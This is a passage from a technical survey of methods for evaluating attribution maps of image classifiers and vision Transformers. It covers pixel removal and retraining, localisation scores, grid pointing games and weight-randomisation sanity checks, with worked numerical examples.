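If either part is enough, only highest-first removal reveals that the second map has missed the snout, whereas if the model needs both, only lowest-first removal reveals it. This is a good reason to run both orders, and it means they can conflict even if neither is broken. Wu and colleagues found that integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, was the best method on three highest-first measures and the worst on a lowest-first measure. They attribute such conflicts to the tests, but redundant or interacting patches could also contribute.

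### The shape of the hole

The outline of the removed region can contain information about the class. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region restored on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon. The insertion score of a map for "balloon" then rises because of the mask's shape, not because of what the pixels show.

The problem is worse when someone trains a new classifier on the damaged images, because it can learn to predict the class from the masks. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a task in which the class is the side of the image that contains an object. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole there, and the new classifier can tell the class from the hole's position. Its accuracy doesn't drop, so the correct map gets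 the score of a useless one.

They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal and filling:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how well a new classifier can do. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give about the class once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask gives on its own, which is the leak. The third is the information the mask would add if the filled image were already known, and it can cancel the leak.

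In the left-or-right task with two equally common classes, the class is one bit of information. The first term is 0 because the remaining pixels add nothing once the mask is known, and the second is 1 because the mask determines the class. If the hole is visible, the mask can be read from the image, so the third term is 0 and the classifier can recover the full bit, 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the fill hides the hole perfectly, the third term is 1 and the classifier can recover nothing, which is the correct result. Rong and colleagues found that the leak is also significant for common attribution methods on real images.

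### Retraining the model

Remove and Retrain (ROAR), from Hooker and colleagues, replaces the highest-scored pixels in every training and test image with the mean colour, trains a new network from scratch on the modified training images, and measures its accuracy on the modified test images. Retraining ensures that the network is tested on images like those it was trained on. If the map is good, accuracy should still fall quickly as more pixels are replaced.

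ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each to compare 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image collections. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, because of the computing time.

Retraining also means the test no longer examines the model that the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR shows how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, rather than those of a particular model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too, and that if it doesn't, they were either uninformative or redundant.

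The second half of this argument matters for finding shortcuts, such as the horse detector's reliance on a source tag. A faithful map would mark the tag, so ROAR would remove it from the training images, and the new network could learn to recognise the horses instead. Its accuracy might not fall at all, because the tag was redundant in the dataset. ROAR therefore can't distinguish the faithful map from a bad one, even though the tag was essential to the original model.

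ROAR also seems to favour blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished attribution maps without using the model or the data. This can't add information about how the model decides, yet it often improved the ROAR scores. On three image datasets, blurrier masks were consistently associated with better results. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, smoothing one of the maps had likewise made it perform about as well as Grad-CAM. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so removing a solid block removes all copies of a detail, while removing scattered pixels leaves some behind. This also makes it risky to compare a coarse patch-level map with a finely detailed one.

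### Better fills and missing tokens

Remove and Debias (ROAD), from Rong and colleagues, tests the original model without retraining it and uses a better fill for the removed pixels. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the shape of the removed region harder to detect. Rong and colleagues report that ROAD uses up to 99 percent less computation than retraining. It also ranked integrated gradients and two smoothed variants consistently, whereas their ranking under ROAR depended on whether the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring pixels were removed first.

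Song and colleagues found that blurry maps score better under ROAD too. Averaging neighbouring pixels also can't reconstruct what was behind a large object, so removing a whole dog leaves a smooth patch that may still be unlike the images the model was trained on.

Vision Transformers allow patches to be removed more directly, by leaving their tokens out of the sequence. No fill is needed because attention works with any number of tokens and the position embeddings encode where the remaining patches belong. TIS uses this property to compute its maps. *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures* (2026) uses it for positive and negative perturbation on 10,000 questions about images.

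Dropping tokens still does more than remove their content. Each row of attention weights has to sum to one, so the remaining tokens take over the weight of the missing ones. In the dog-and-cat example, the class token's weights in head 1 are 0.2 on itself, 0.7 on the dog and 0.1 on the cat. If the dog token is dropped and the raw attention scores stay the same, the other two weights rise to 0.67 and 0.33, so the cat's weight more than triples. The positions of the remaining tokens also reveal the shape of the gap, and a model trained only on complete images was never trained on such a short sequence.

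Tokens must be removed before the first layer, because in later layers their content has already spread to other tokens, and a high-norm token may hold information from the whole image. Removing a patch of sky at the input tests whether the model's output depends on those pixels, which is the relevant test for an attribution map of the image. Removing the patch's high-norm token after layer 6 instead tests whether the output depends on whatever information the model has stored in that token.

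### When two objects compete

Class probabilities sum to one, so in a photograph of a dog and a cat, removing the cat can raise the probability of "dog". For example, if these are the only two classes and each animal adds 2 to its own logit and nothing to the other, removing the cat raises the probability of "dog" without changing the "dog" logit.

| Animals left in the image | "Dog" logit | "Dog" probability |
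|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 2 | 0.50 |
| Dog only | 2 | 0.88 |
| Cat only | 0 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |

Removing the cat leaves the "dog" logit unchanged but raises the probability of "dog" from 0.50 to 0.88. A map that explains the probability should therefore give the cat patch the lowest score in the image, because the cat is evidence against "dog". A map that explains the logit may give the cat the same score of zero as the irrelevant grass, and the probability curve then depends on the order in which the test removes them.

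Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, observed this competition on real images. They stitched a photograph of a zebra to each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs of other things and drew maps for the original class. Their method keeps negative gradients, so it gave the zebra the lowest scores, and removing the lowest-scored pixels first removed the zebra first. Early in the removal, the model recognised the original class more often than it had in the complete stitched image. In this removal order, the method clearly outperformed Chefer's simpler rule, which sets negative values to zero. The two methods performed very similarly when the highest-scored pixels were removed first.

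Cui and colleagues call removal tests a crude indicator and explain the second result. If a map gives the background or the other object a positive score, removing the highest-scoring pixels first won't reveal the mistake as long as the target object scores higher.

Logits have the opposite weakness, because they can respond to evidence that many classes share. Cui and colleagues quote an observation from the TIS paper that maps for the correct class were often poor when the model had predicted another class. Leaving out the final softmax made these maps highlight the object but also made them less class-specific. The sensible choice is to test a map on the quantity it explains. A logit map should be tested on the logit, and a contrast map, which explains why one class scored higher than the others, should be tested on the probability. A study that reports only probability curves gives signed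 and contrastive methods an advantage on images with several objects.

The choice of target class matters even more. Rollout gives the dog patch 0.34 and the cat patch 0.28 for either class, so the test always removes the dog patch first. The probability of "dog" then goes from 0.50 to 0.12 and back to 0.50, with an area under the curve of 0.31. Removing the cat patch first gives 0.50, 0.88 and 0.50, with an area of 0.69. The difference of 0.38 is the best possible result for this image. For "cat", the same removal order gives −0.38, the worst possible result, so the average over both classes is zero.

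Rollout would therefore get a perfect score on a test that scores only "dog". To penalise a class-agnostic map, a test has to score the class of every object in the same image, each time using the map and the output for that class. On real photographs, rollout's average score will still be above zero because it ranks both animals above the background, but it can't rank the right animal first for both classes.

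Chefer and colleagues tested the true class as well as the predicted one, but this isn't enough to show whether a map depends on the class, because the two differ only on images that the model misclassifies. Su and Luo's tests on VOC images with two classes are better suited to this. Rollout did worse than AGCAM in those tests, mostly when the highest-scored patches were removed first. The area under the curve was then 0.71 for rollout and 0.50 for AGCAM (lower is better). When the lowest-scored patches were removed first, the areas were closer, at 0.86 and 0.93 (higher is better).

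### Maps trained to pass the test

In AHA, Schinagl and colleagues train a separate network, the explainer, to produce maps with a low deletion area and a high insertion area for a fixed classifier. Computing these areas requires sorting the pixels by score, which gives no useful gradient because a tiny change in a score either leaves the order unchanged or makes it jump. AHA replaces the strict order with a table of fractional ranks, so that a region can be, for example, 70 percent removed at a given step and training can adjust its score gradually.

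*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* had already used differentiable versions of both scores in training, and MDA had optimised them separately for each image. MDA takes almost 14 seconds per map, whereas AHA takes 0.016 seconds once its explainer has been trained.

On ViT-B/16, averaged over the three fills, AHA scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion for the predicted class. TIS scored 0.142 and 0.638. AHA can also adjust its explainer to the test image, using the same objective. Three steps of this adjustment improved its scores to 0.122 and 0.649, better than all the other methods.

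A good score on a test is weaker evidence of faithfulness if the method was trained on that test. The explainer may have learned to select pixels whose replacement happens to confuse the classifier, rather than the pixels the classifier normally uses. An explainer trained by removing single pixels could exploit weaknesses of the particular classifier, so Schinagl and colleagues removed whole regions during training, varied their size and position, and penalised isolated peaks.

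They also tested AHA on measures it was not trained on. It had the best ROAD score of four methods, with a lowest-first minus highest-first difference of 0.555, against 0.543 for TIS. On MAS, a version of deletion and insertion that accounts for the sizes of the scores, it came second to MDA, with 0.471 against 0.497. These results make it less likely that AHA merely exploits one fill. But ROAD and MAS are also removal tests, so they could share any weakness common to such tests.

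Schinagl and colleagues also used maps from an explainer trained for ViT-B/32, without any adjustment, to explain ViT-B/16 on images that ViT-B/16 classified correctly. Insertion minus deletion was 0.650, compared with 0.715 for the explainer trained on ViT-B/16 itself. MDA scored 0.624 even though it had optimised its maps for ViT-B/16. This is probably because, as they suggest, both classifiers rely on much the same parts of the object. A map can therefore score very well on ordinary photographs without containing any information about the particular model it is supposed to explain.

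The difference matters when a model has learned something unusual. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with a white circle added to every training image of sunglasses, and its accuracy on sunglasses with a circle rose to 100 percent. In the examples they show, the explainer trained on the original model first highlighted ordinary features of the class. The map moved to the circle only after several adjustment steps, which used the effect of removing pixels from the fine-tuned model's input.

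## Evaluating a map against object locations

Location tests compare an attribution map with a box or outline that people have drawn around an object. They don't require altering images or retraining the model, so they avoid the main problems of pixel removal. But they measure localization, and a high score is evidence of faithfulness only if the model used the object.

### Pointing at the object

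*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game. For each class present in an image, the highest point of that class's map counts as a hit if it falls on any object of the class, and as a miss otherwise. The score is the share of hits for each class, averaged over the classes.

The pointing game checks only whether a map's highest point is on the object, so a map that covers the whole background can still score perfectly. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) reports that earlier researchers found the game too forgiving. The paper uses an extended version that counts every point above a threshold as a hit or a miss.

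The energy-based pointing game, from *Score-CAM* (2019), uses the whole map. With sᵢ for the score of pixel i,

energy score = (Σ sᵢ over the object) / (Σ sᵢ over the image)

Both versions depend on how the scores are processed beforehand. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, take absolute values. If a map for "dog" has 0.8 on the dog and −0.9 on the cat, this moves its peak to the cat. The map then counts as a miss because it correctly marked the cat as evidence against "dog".

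### Chance levels and central objects

If a map's peak is equally likely to be anywhere in the image, the probability that it falls inside a box equals the fraction of the image the box covers. For a box that covers half the image, a random map scores 0.5 on average. Over many images, the chance level is the average of these fractions. A completely flat map's energy score has the same value.

In the test images of Nishankar and colleagues, the bounding boxes covered 59 percent of the image on average, and random points fell inside them 61 percent of the time. The area inside the objects' exact outlines was only 18 percent of the image, so the chance level for an energy score based on outlines was 0.18.

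Tolerance margins also raise the chance that a random point counts as a hit. Zhang and colleagues enlarged each object by 15 pixels on every side to make the comparison fair to very coarse maps. In a 224 × 224 image, this turns a 50 × 50 pixel object into an 80 × 80 pixel target and raises the chance of a random hit from 5 to 13 percent.

Random points are still too easy to beat, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. A centred square box that covers half of a 224 × 224 image is about 158 pixels wide, so any map that peaks within 79 pixels of the centre scores a hit, regardless of what the model computed. Zhang and colleagues measured how well always pointing at the centre of the image scores. The table compares the result with three methods on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. Excitation backprop is a relative of LRP that passes the class score backward through positive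 weights only, and its contrastive version subtracts a map for "not this class".

| Hits (percent) | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive version | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

In the difficult images, the target class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. A random point would therefore hit less than 25 percent of the time before the margin is counted, but the centre point hit 42.6 percent of the time on VOC. On another network, CNN-S, LRP scored 68.1 percent on all VOC images, slightly worse than the 69.5 percent for the centre point, which requires no access to the model.

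*Score-CAM* leaves out images in which the object covers more than half the area. On 500 of the remaining images, the Score-CAM method put 63.7 percent of its total score inside the box, compared with 48.1 percent for Grad-CAM. Two later papers drew random ImageNet images and found much smaller gaps. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) reports 51.1 percent for Score-CAM and 47.8 for Grad-CAM, and *IS-CAM* (2020) reports 43.1 and 42.7 on VGG-16, the network used in the original test. Image selection may explain part of the difference. The percentages also mean little without the average box size, because 43 percent is a good result if the boxes cover a fifth of the image and worse than chance if they cover half.

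### Segmentation scores and the threshold

Segmentation scores measure how well the map traces the object. Most of them first label every pixel above a chosen threshold as object and the rest as background. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels labeled correctly. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap between the labeled area and the true object, divided by the total area the two cover. Average precision needs no threshold. It is computed by ranking the pixels from highest to lowest score, finding at each object pixel the share of pixels up to that point that lie on the object, and averaging these shares. A random ranking scores roughly the object's share of the image.

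The earlier example of a rollout map with one bright patch of sky shows how much these measures can differ. The dog covers 20 of 196 patches. After rescaling, the sky patch scores 1, each dog patch scores 0.05, and the remaining patches score 0.

| Measure | Result for the dog |
|---|---|
| Pointing game | miss |
| Energy score before rescaling | 0.11 |
| Energy score after rescaling | 0.50 |
| IoU, threshold 0.5 | 0 |
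| IoU, threshold at the map's mean | 0.95 |
| Pixel accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Average precision | 0.87 |

A threshold of 0.5 marks only the sky. The mean of the map is about 0.01, and a threshold at that value marks the whole dog plus one patch outside it. Pixel accuracy is high even when the marking misses the dog, because most of the image is background. Rescaling subtracts the lowest score from every patch, which removes the faint layer that rollout spreads over the background and raises the energy score from 0.11 to 0.50.

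Published results show the same effects. On VOC images with more than one class, Leem and Seo measured similar pixel accuracies for rollout (0.69), Chefer's method (0.73) and AGCAM (0.75), but AGCAM's IoU was more than three times that of either other method. Chefer and colleagues set the threshold at each map's mean, and rollout's mean IoU was 6.5 points below that of their own method. In average precision the gap was just over 1 point, 84.8 against 86.0. Rollout ranked the pixels almost as well, so much of its IoU deficit came from where the threshold fell.

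"Mean IoU" can also refer to the average of the object's IoU and the background's, as in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025). In the dog example with a threshold of 0.5, the object's IoU is 0 and the background's is 0.89, so the mean is 0.45 even though the map marks none of the object. The abbreviation "AP" can be ambiguous too, since *AtMan* (2023) uses it for the share of the total score that lies on the object, which is the energy score.

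Some conventions limit the score a map can reach. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) marks the top 60 percent of patches in each head's attention map. For the dog, that is about 118 patches, so even a perfect ranking would have an IoU of only 0.17. The paper then reports the head that best matches the true outline. This shows whether some head contains the object's shape, but a user without the outline would not know which head to pick.

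A fixed threshold can rank an uninformative map above a useful one. If a map marks half the image at random and the object covers half, the two overlap on a quarter of the image and together cover three quarters, so the IoU is 0.33. In the ImageNet test by Leem and Seo, full LRP had an IoU of 0.26 and Chefer's method 0.20. LRP's marking had a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.51, about the same as marking half the image at random. Chefer's method did much better on pixel removal, where the difference between the lowest-first and highest-first areas was 0.340, compared with 0.015 for LRP. IoU still ranked LRP higher because so little of Chefer's maps passes the threshold.

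Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem in a second test. They drew a box around every part of the map above a threshold, which they tuned for each method on separate images. The best threshold ranged from zero to five times the map's mean, so using the same one throughout would have favoured some methods.

The contrastive version of excitation backprop clearly won the pointing game but did badly in this test. Its boxes were wrong for 57.0 percent of images, compared with 38.7 percent for the ordinary version. Subtracting the other map leaves only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to place a point on the object but not to draw a box around all of it.

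### Scoring every class in the image

To test whether maps depend on the class, researchers usually take VOC or COCO images with several labelled classes, draw a map for each class, and score each map only on that class's objects. If an image contains two classes whose objects don't overlap, a class-agnostic map has the same peak for both and can hit an object of at most one class, so its score on such images can't exceed 50 percent.

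Bounding boxes weaken this limit because they often overlap. The boxes of a horse and its rider share a large area, and a peak there counts as a hit for both. Zhang and colleagues used boxes for VOC but object outlines for COCO, which mostly prevent these double hits.

Natural scenes also differ in the number and size of their objects, so the score expected by chance changes from image to image. Using a grid of photographs keeps this level constant. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) introduced this test, called the grid pointing game, and Wróbel and colleagues used it to test DAVE. It measures the share of a map's positive attribution that falls in the cell containing the target class. With n × n photographs, a perfect map scores 1, and a map spread evenly over the grid scores 1/n².

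On a ViT with 196 patches, each cell of a 2 × 2 grid holds 7 × 7 = 49 patches. If a class-agnostic map gives every patch the same score, each class gets 49/196 = 0.25. The table adds two other maps, a class-agnostic one that favours the first cell and a class-specific one.

| Map | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-agnostic, even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
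| Class-agnostic, uneven | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Class-specific | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The uneven map looks good if one scores only the class in the first cell. Scoring all four classes brings it back to 0.25.

Test designers choose photographs that the model classifies confidently when each is shown alone. Rao and colleagues, for example, required a confidence of at least 0.99. If the model can't recognise a photograph, there is no reason to expect the map for its class to fall on it. This selection makes the test fairer but limits it to easy images.

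A grid score can also reflect how much of the network a method explains. Grad-CAM usually starts from a late layer, while gradient methods go back to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and input times gradient at the same final layer of a convolutional network, both localized about as well as Grad-CAM. On VGG11, heavy smoothing also let integrated gradients computed at the pixels beat Grad-CAM at the final layer. Smoothing adds no information about the model, but it lets positive and negative noise cancel, so a low score for the raw map doesn't prove that it lacked the information.

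### Grids on a vision Transformer

Four photographs of 224 × 224 pixels make a grid of 448 × 448, or 784 patches, but a standard ViT has learned position embeddings for only 196. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023), in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, therefore shrank the grids to 224 × 224. Each photograph then has 49 patches instead of 196, and position embeddings that normally mark the upper left corner of a scene are applied to a whole photograph. The model may no longer recognise a photograph that it classified with near certainty at full size. A low score would then be due to the model rather than the map, so it makes sense to check the four logits on the grid.

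A second complication is that attention lets every token in a ViT receive information from all four cells in the first layer, so Grad-CAM may attribute to one cell evidence that came from another. In a convolutional network, information spreads between cells gradually, a little further with each layer.

Böhle and colleagues used 250 such grids to test B-cos ViTs, models redesigned so that each logit is exactly a sum of contributions from the input. Maps of these contributions scored 2.47 times as high as rollout, the best of the other methods on the same models. Rollout's average over all four classes has to be 0.25, so the contribution maps must have scored about 0.62. The other methods, including an adapted Grad-CAM, can't have averaged more than 0.25.

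Böhle and colleagues tested several methods on conventional ViTs, including Chefer's, and integrated gradients scored highest. The built-in maps of the B-cos models scored 2.32 times as high, which puts integrated gradients at about 27 percent, barely above chance. Wróbel and colleagues, by contrast, measured 55 percent for Chefer's method on grids with ViT-B/16. The models may explain the difference, since Böhle and colleagues placed their Transformers on top of a frozen convolutional network. The shrinking may also have contributed.

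### Disconnecting the cells

Even a low grid score doesn't prove that a map is wrong, because features in another cell can influence the target logit, as in the grid with two dogs of different breeds. Rao and colleagues rule this out in a stricter test called DiFull. They pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each cell its own classifier, which pools only that cell's features. Pixels in the other cells provably cannot affect the logit, so any attribution the map gives them is an error.

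Disconnecting a cell sets the weights that lead from it to zero, which guarantees that the cell cannot influence the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that removing pixels does not guarantee this, because the hole itself can influence the model.

DiFull also repeats one class, using different photographs in the upper left and lower right cells. Only one of them can affect the logit under test, but Grad-CAM highlighted both. It applies its averaged channel weights to the whole grid, so similar features in the other photograph also light up. LayerCAM, which keeps the gradients at their positions, did not highlight the other photograph.

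Passing DiFull is weak evidence in a method's favour. Gradient methods scored almost perfectly because the gradient at a disconnected pixel is zero. When applied at the pixels of ordinary grids, the same methods put nearly as much positive score outside the correct cell as inside it. DiFull also can't measure how well a map distributes its scores within the correct cell.

Both papers by Rao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Running the disconnected test on a ViT would require blocking attention between the cells and giving each cell its own class token. Rollout would then get a perfect score, because each class token receives no information from the other cells and its row of the rollout matrix is zero there. But rollout would still return the same map for every class. The disconnected test would therefore detect Grad-CAM's averaging error but not rollout's main fault, which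 the ordinary grid reveals. Blocking attention also changes the computation being studied, since a ViT normally mixes information from all regions of an image.

### When the model doesn't look at the object

Measures based on boxes and outlines assume that the model's evidence lies on the object, which was false for the horse detector that relied on a source tag. Suppose a model takes 30 percent of its evidence for "boat" from the boat and 70 percent from the water around it. A faithful map has an energy score of 0.30 and probably fails the pointing game, while a map that simply traces the boat scores 1 on both. These measures test plausibility in that sense, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, calls the pointing game "human-centric".

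Zhang and colleagues' map for "sink" peaked on the faucet, and their map for "skis" peaked on the ski poles. They attributed both misses to these objects often appearing together, which suggests that the network had learned to use the faucet and the poles. The pointing game counts such maps as failures of the method. In another photograph, their map for "father" fell mostly on the child, but they treated this as information about what the classifier had learned rather than as an error.

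Leaving out misclassified images, as Leem and Seo do, doesn't solve the problem, because a model that relies on water still classifies most boats correctly. Conversely, *Score-CAM* notes that its maps can locate objects well even when the network classifies poorly, and shows an example from a network with 22 percent accuracy.

Grids partly answer the objection because they count the whole photograph as correct. In a grid, the map for "boat" may highlight the boat or the water, as long as it stays in the boat's cell. A faithful map therefore no longer loses points for showing context, but the score doesn't measure whether the map highlights the one the model used. If another cell shows a duck on a lake, its water may also raise the "boat" logit, and a faithful map again loses points for highlighting it. Disconnecting the cells prevents this, but the test then evaluates an altered model.

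To test the assumption directly, one can show the model the boat on a plain background, then the water without the boat, and keep only images in which the boat alone preserves the logit and the water alone does not. It is more reasonable to expect the map to fall on the boat in these images. However, a cut-out boat on grey is unlike the training images, and the hole left in the water still has the shape of a boat. Even if the boat alone is enough for the model to recognise it, the model may also have used the water in the original photograph, for example to decide between "boat" and a similar class.

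## Evaluating a map with randomised weights and known causes

Location tests assume that the model relies on the object. One way to avoid this assumption is to erase what the model has learned by randomising its weights, then check whether its attribution maps change. Another is to build images or training data in which the correct evidence is known in advance.

### Destroying what the model has learned

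An edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image without a model, yet its output can look much like an attribution map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, concluded that people can't tell by eye whether a map depends on the model, and proposed two tests.

The model randomisation test replaces learned weights with random ones and recomputes the map. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, describes other versions that randomise all the weights at once or start from the input end. If the map stays the same after all the learned weights are replaced, it can't explain what the model learned.

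The data randomisation test shuffles the training labels and trains a new model on them. A large network can memorise shuffled labels, so Adebayo and colleagues' model reached over 95 percent accuracy on the training images, while its accuracy on new images stayed at chance. A useful method should produce different maps for this model than for one trained on the true labels.

They ran the tests on Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet, and on small networks for digits and clothing. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which removes negative gradients on the way back to the image, failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers they randomised. Sixt and colleagues later found that most LRP-type methods fail too. In their tests, randomising the last layer sometimes only flipped the sign of the whole map, so they also compared each new map with an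 inverted copy of the original.

For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. Suppose a digit image has values of 0.9 and 0.8 at two ink pixels and 0 everywhere else. With gradients of 2 and −1, input times gradient gives these pixels scores of 1.8 and −0.8. If randomisation changes the gradients to −1 and 2, both signs flip and the scores become −0.9 and 1.6. A map of absolute values still highlights the same two pixels, because every blank pixel scores zero whatever its gradient. On Inception v3, the rank correlation of signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while absolute maps still showed the outline of the photographed bird.

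### What else affects the verdict

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail the randomisation test. When a digit is the only thing in the picture, a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may reasonably do the same. They therefore trained a network on a different task, telling whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

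Their examples show that guided backpropagation depends on at least some of the network's weights. But they compared networks that differed in many layers, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that randomising only the last layer leaves the map unchanged. A method can reflect the features that early layers detect and still ignore how the classifier uses those features.

The similarity measure can also favour the wrong methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images are. For matching regions of maps A and B, one of its factors is

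(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two regions, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.6 gives 0.60 and a covariance of zero gives 0.005. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so a method that returned fresh random noise every time would score almost perfectly. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

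Binder and colleagues found a similar conflict on three convolutional networks. Gradient methods did better than guided backpropagation when the researchers randomised the model, but guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than gradient methods when they blurred the highest-scoring regions of the image.

Randomising from the output end also leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, no classifier on top of them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in another group of the same size, then with random weights the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one at most about 3 percent of the time.

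Residual connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new logits still clearly correlated with the old ones, and the LRP map barely changed because most of the relevance bypassed that layer. A vision Transformer has two residual connections in every layer, so randomising a single block should also leave a faithful map with some similarity to the original. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but that a larger change doesn't make one method better than another.

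Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in two ways in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One version randomises the weights starting from the input end and averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. Gradient methods lost most from the averaging, and the largest gap in similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

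The other version doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is high when the scores spread evenly over the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy after randomising the whole model:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

Suppose a trained model's map has 90 percent of its pixels in one bin and 10 percent in another, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If the random model's map fills four bins equally, its entropy is 1.39 and the result is about 3.3. This version assumes that a random model should produce a complicated map. A method that returned a flat map for the random model would get −1, the lowest possible result, although giving every region equal importance is sensible for a model that has learned nothing.

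The rankings changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now ranked above the gradient methods. In some settings, Grad-CAM ranked below random attributions, though by a small margin. Every method's maps changed to some degree under randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass a pass-or-fail test. Like the earlier studies, theirs did not test Transformers.

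### Randomising parts of a vision Transformer

The rollout formula shows which parts of a ViT the test has to randomise. Grad-CAM, included for comparison, is computed from the normalised tokens that enter the last attention block.

| Randomised part | Class scores | Rollout map | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head | change | identical | can change |
| Last layer's MLP block and value matrices | change | identical | can change |
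| Last layer's query and key matrices | change | changes | can change |
| Any earlier layer | change | changes | can change |

Rollout passes the sanity check if a study randomises the whole model, because the attention weights change, but fails if the study randomises only the classification head, because the maps before and after have a correlation of exactly 1. Similarly, rollout maps change if one retrains the whole model on shuffled labels, but not if one trains only a new head on fixed layers. A report that rollout passes therefore means little unless the study states what it randomised.

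Other explanations of Transformers do change when the classification head is randomised. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a ViT-based model that compares parts of a bird or aircraft with learned class prototypes. Replacing only the prototypes with random ones lowered accuracy on birds from 92.0 to 1.5 percent, and the new explanations had a rank correlation of 0 with the old ones. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tests HiT, a Transformer built for patch-level explanations. Randomising its classification layer produced maps whose correlation with the originals was below 0.5, and randomising further layers changed the similarity little.

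Some protocols can't detect that rollout ignores the class. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and computes one minus the absolute correlation between the maps. In a typical implementation, ViT-Base has 50 weight matrices, counting each layer's queries, keys and values as one. Only the head and three matrices in the last layer can never affect rollout, so any ten matrices include at least six that can change the map. Taking the absolute correlation also means that a map that turns into its exact negative counts as unchanged.

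The paper's second check shuffles the image's pixels and tests whether the map changes. Passing shows only that the map depends on the image, which is also true of an edge detector's output.

Randomising attention itself can also leave rollout almost unchanged if the randomisation stops near the top. If the rows of the lower layers' product are already nearly alike, new weights in the last layer hardly change the class token's row. For example, if the Dobrushin coefficient of that product is 0.1, random attention in the last layer can move at most 5 percent of the class token's weight, because half of the token's mixed row in that layer is fixed. A deep model could therefore keep almost the same rollout map through the first steps of a top-down test, for much the same reason that its map is blurred.

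### Synthetic scenes and birds with removable parts

Randomising the weights shows whether a map depends on the model, but not whether it marks the right evidence. Synthetic images allow a more direct check, because their designers decide what determines the answer.

CLEVR-XAI uses computer-generated scenes of simple solids, with questions such as what colour a particular cube is. The object the question asks about is the expected evidence, and the score measures how much of the map falls on it. Using generated scenes removes photographers' habits and most background clues, but the test still assumes that a model that answers correctly relied on the right object. Nishankar and colleagues list CLEVR-XAI as a test of gradient and CAM methods on convolutional networks only, so its results can't show how rollout or Grad-CAM behaves on a ViT.

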